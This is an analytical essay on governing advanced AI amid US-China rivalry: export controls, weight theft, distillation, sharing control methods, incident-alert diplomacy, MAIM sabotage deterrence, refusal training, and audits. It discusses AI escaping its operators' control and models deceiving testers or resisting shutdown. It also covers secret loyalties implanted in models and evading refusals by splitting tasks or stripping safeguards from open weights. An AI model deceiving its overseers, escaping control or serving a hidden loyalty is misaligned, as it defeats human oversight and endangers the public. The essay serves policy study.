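Controls that leak can still slow a country down, but they won't necessarily make it more careful. In some models of technology races, a hostile state that is only slightly behind takes the biggest risks. China is also building its own chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, though he thought the country's chip industry was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI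 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Chip controls do even less to stop a terrorist group, which would download a model rather than train one. Security and release policies matter more against such groups.

State-backed thieves are much harder to keep out than terrorists. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal model weights and five levels of security against them. They thought that reaching the highest level, which is meant to withstand any state's best hackers, would take years and require government help. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop terrorists, criminals and most other attackers, but it did not claim it could stop a sophisticated state that singled it out.

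A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The rival chooses which answers to train on, so it can copy the model's programming skill and leave out its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026).

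Developers can keep model weights from terrorists for a while, and give defenders time to prepare, by withholding the weights or releasing them in stages. DeepSeek's new release policy could do this for the most dangerous Chinese models. It would not restrain the Chinese government, which could order a company to hand over the weights. Withholding weights also leaves the best AI with a few companies and the officials who oversee them, and this exclusive access could make an AI-enabled coup easier.

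### Sharing control methods with rivals

Under the share-of-harm rule, a ruler who bears 5% of the harm rejects a safeguard that costs 1 unit and is worth 0.5 units to him. If foreign researchers have already developed the method and he can install it for 0.2 units, he accepts it, even if he is no kinder or more accountable than before.

Making safeguards cheaper works only for those that keep an AI under its operator's control. A ruler rejects a safeguard that protects the public if it blocks his plans, even if it is free. Cheaper safeguards also don't change the incentives of a group that wants to release an AI nobody can stop.

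Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since the attacks of September 2001 helping Pakistan, then under military rule, to guard its arsenal. American officials considered sharing the electronic locks that stop anyone from detonating a warhead without a code. They decided against it for legal reasons, and the Pakistanis suspected that American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch". A dictator might similarly distrust foreign software for controlling his AI. He would worry less about published methods that his own engineers could inspect and rebuild.

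The main objection to sharing methods for keeping AI obedient is that they work for whoever owns the AI. An obedient AI could replace people whom a dictator cannot fully trust, and handle more information than the officials who ran planned economies. Researchers who make AI more reliable may therefore remove limits that even Stalin faced. Reliable AI is also easier to sell, so progress in control may attract investment and bring powerful AI sooner. Some who accept this argument think researchers should keep their best control methods private, or that slowing AI development would be wiser than making AI easier to control.

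How strong the objection is depends on what the ruler would do without the methods. Suppose that his AI has a 30% chance of escaping his control if he builds it without them, and a 10% chance if he has them:

| Situation | Chance that an AI escapes | Chance that he gets an obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing, and he builds it anyway | 30% | 70% |
| No sharing, and fear stops him half the time | 15% | 35% |
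| Others share the methods, and he builds it | 10% | 90% |

If he would build the AI anyway, sharing cuts the chance of an escape by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of an obedient AI by the same amount. If fear might have stopped him, sharing cuts the chance of an escape by only 5 points and raises the chance of an obedient AI by 55.

The evidence so far suggests that a ruler would build powerful AI even without methods for controlling it. American and Chinese companies keep developing more capable models although they cannot guarantee control of them, and China's safety framework calls development the "first priority". If the choice is between an AI that obeys a tyrant and one that obeys nobody, withholding the methods makes it more likely that the AI gains enormous power instead of the tyrant. That is a reason to share them only if an AI that obeys nobody would be worse.

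What researchers share also matters. A demonstration that a model can deceive its testers gives a tyrant nothing he can use against his subjects, and it might frighten him into waiting. A test of whether a model accepts being switched off is nearly as harmless. A technique that made a model permanently loyal to one person, and resistant to retraining by anyone else, would be much more useful to a tyrant. Researchers could reasonably publish the tests and be more careful with the technique. The shared work would also have to improve safety a lot, because a small improvement can raise the total risk, as it did in Stafford and colleagues' race model.

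### Agreements between governments that fear the same accident

No court can make a dictator keep an international agreement, so he will keep it only if he expects to gain by it. A shared fear of losing control of AI could give him a reason. An AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could copy itself to American computers, or the reverse. Each government is therefore better off if the other tests its systems properly, and each may accept some tests of its own systems in return.

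Rival governments have no reason to bargain with each other over most safeguards that protect the public. If Beijing promised that its AI would refuse to identify dissidents, it would give up something it wanted, and the American government would be no safer. The exception is a safeguard against a common enemy. Both governments would suffer if a cult released a disease, so they could agree that models available to the public must not help anyone make one.

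The Soviet Union made both kinds of promise during the Cold War. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, it promised to respect human rights, in a deal that also gave it Western acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. The physicist Yuri Orlov set up a group in Moscow to monitor whether the government kept this promise. The police arrested him in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. The agreement gave dissidents something to cite but did not stop the government from imprisoning them. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union signed a convention requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It had an interest in this promise because fallout from a foreign reactor could reach Soviet territory.

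American and Chinese talks on AI have so far followed the Chernobyl pattern. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would discuss AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents. His talks with Chinese officials left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Later that week in Washington, the two leaders approved a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as both governments put it (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues had predicted something close to this in *AI Safety* (2026), which told readers to expect little agreement.

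In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He added that their interests would not always align, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, he said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They are due to meet again in Miami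 in mid-December.

Testing, human command and warnings about accidents are all control safeguards, but nothing the two governments have announced would limit what either may do to its own people with an AI that works. The control safeguards are also still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

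A closed government may also fail to give a warning that it sincerely promised. Xi can report an accident to Washington only if he hears about it, and a laboratory director may hide it from him, as Soviet officials hid their mistakes from Moscow. Foreigners would find it hard to check the laboratory's safeguards, because satellite photographs of a data centre do not show whether engineers ran a shutdown test or what the result was.

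These measures would not work on terrorist groups. A group that wants a ceasefire or a prisoner exchange may negotiate for one, but inspectors cannot visit a secret cell that has no declared laboratory, and a cult that wants everyone dead does not share other people's fear of a catastrophe.

### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project

A government that cannot persuade a rival to be careful might threaten to wreck the rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival rushing to build superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the project, because the rival might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the state probably can stop it, because a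 data centre is large, fragile and hard to hide. The state might start by using spies or hackers to quietly spoil the training of a model, and eventually bomb the data centre. If every great power expects such sabotage, none will try to seize a decisive lead.

The threat means that a ruler can no longer expect other people to bear most of the harm. Suppose he has spent $38 billion on a data centre and thinks his rivals have a 50% chance of wrecking it. His own government then stands to lose $19 billion on average, which matters to him even if he cares little about the public.

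Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to maintain this balance deliberately. States would tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to reassure them.

Critics of the idea doubt that states could detect the right projects in time. Satellites can find a building that uses a gigawatt of electricity, but it looks the same whether it is serving chatbots or training a superintelligence. A software breakthrough might leave no visible sign. The paper itself lists watching rival AI projects and defining the thresholds for escalation among its "wicked problems", which have no clear technical solution. States might therefore act too late while waiting for certainty, or attack a harmless project out of nervousness.

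An attack on a data centre could also start a war. The country attacked might retaliate against data centres, power stations or satellites, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is easier to understand because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, whereas no comparable event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The two governments have not even published which AI incidents would warrant a telephone call between them.

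Past sabotage has had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium. The Stuxnet computer worm, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around the end of 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a delay of months would matter more in a fast AI race than in a nuclear programme that lasted decades, and that hackers can do damage without killing anyone.

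Another weakness of MAIM as a way to encourage safeguards is that it threatens careful and careless bids for dominance alike. A ruler who tested his superintelligence for years would still frighten his rivals, perhaps more than a careless ruler would, because his system would be more likely to work. To avoid an attack, he might hide the project, keep out foreign inspectors and hurry to finish, all of which would make it less safe. Rivals could reduce this problem by promising not to attack any project that accepted inspection, but only if the ruler believed them.

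The threat to bomb data centres is almost useless against terrorists, who could run a downloaded model on a few computers. A government can still raid a terrorist cell if it finds one, as governments already do.

### Training AI to refuse to help seize power

A developer can try to sell the ruler an AI that refuses to help him abuse his power, instead of trying to change what he wants. During training, the developer rewards the model for refusing to help anyone cancel an election, build a secret loyalty into another model or give unlawful orders to troops. The safeguard is then already part of the product the ruler buys, so nobody has to force him to keep it.

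The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes how the company wants its model to behave. It prohibits Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, and says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

Training of this kind can discourage a plotter inside a government that relies on commercial models, particularly if every supplier does the same. It is less reliable when he divides the plot into innocent-looking tasks, as Hall's tests of coding requests showed. It also doesn't constrain anyone who can train the model himself. A government with its own developers can leave the refusals out. The head of a company may be able to remove them, and anyone with the weights of an open model can do so too. *Superintelligence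 Strategy* classes training a model to refuse harmful requests as a fairly tame technical problem, but getting countries and companies to prevent misuse as a wicked problem.

Some researchers are trying to make safeguards in open models harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for small language models. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training of the kind an attacker might do, with up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But they could use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering looks promising against terrorists, who may not know what to supply. It would be much less useful against a coup, because planning one requires no rare scientific facts. Developers could hardly remove everything about police work, public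 administration and military command and still have a useful model.

### Whistleblowers and outside audits

An AI model's refusals are a stronger safeguard if someone can check that they haven't been removed. An outside auditor with access to the model's weights and training records could look for a hidden loyalty or a version without refusals. An engineer who noticed either could warn a court, a legislature or the press. These checks make it more likely that a leader who removes a safeguard will suffer for it, and they let others force him to restore it.

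Protecting whistleblowers becomes more important as AI replaces officials, because fewer people know about any plot. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of exposing it, cutting their number from 300 to ten lowers the overall chance of exposure from about 95% to 10%. Legal protection that raised each person's chance to 5% would raise the overall chance only to 40%.

American protections are incomplete. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It defines those risks mainly as mass deaths, enormous damage and models that escape control, so an engineer who found that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might have to rely on other laws for protection. The law requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. A state law also cannot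 do much about an AI system that the federal government runs for itself. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September covers audits but is voluntary.

Audits also have risks. An auditor who can inspect a model's weights can leak them, and an auditor paid by the company may be reluctant to fail it. A government could also use compulsory audits to remove refusals it dislikes. A president or a company would find it harder to control an auditor who answers to a legislature or a court than one they had chosen themselves.

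None of these checks are available in a country like North Korea, where an engineer who complained would have no court or newspaper to protect him. Foreign governments can offer him asylum, but that helps only if he can get out. In a democracy, the checks have to be in place before a leader has enough power to refuse them. In 2004, Venezuela's government enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with its allies. After that, anyone who wanted to enforce an audit or protect a whistleblower against the government would have had to go to that court.
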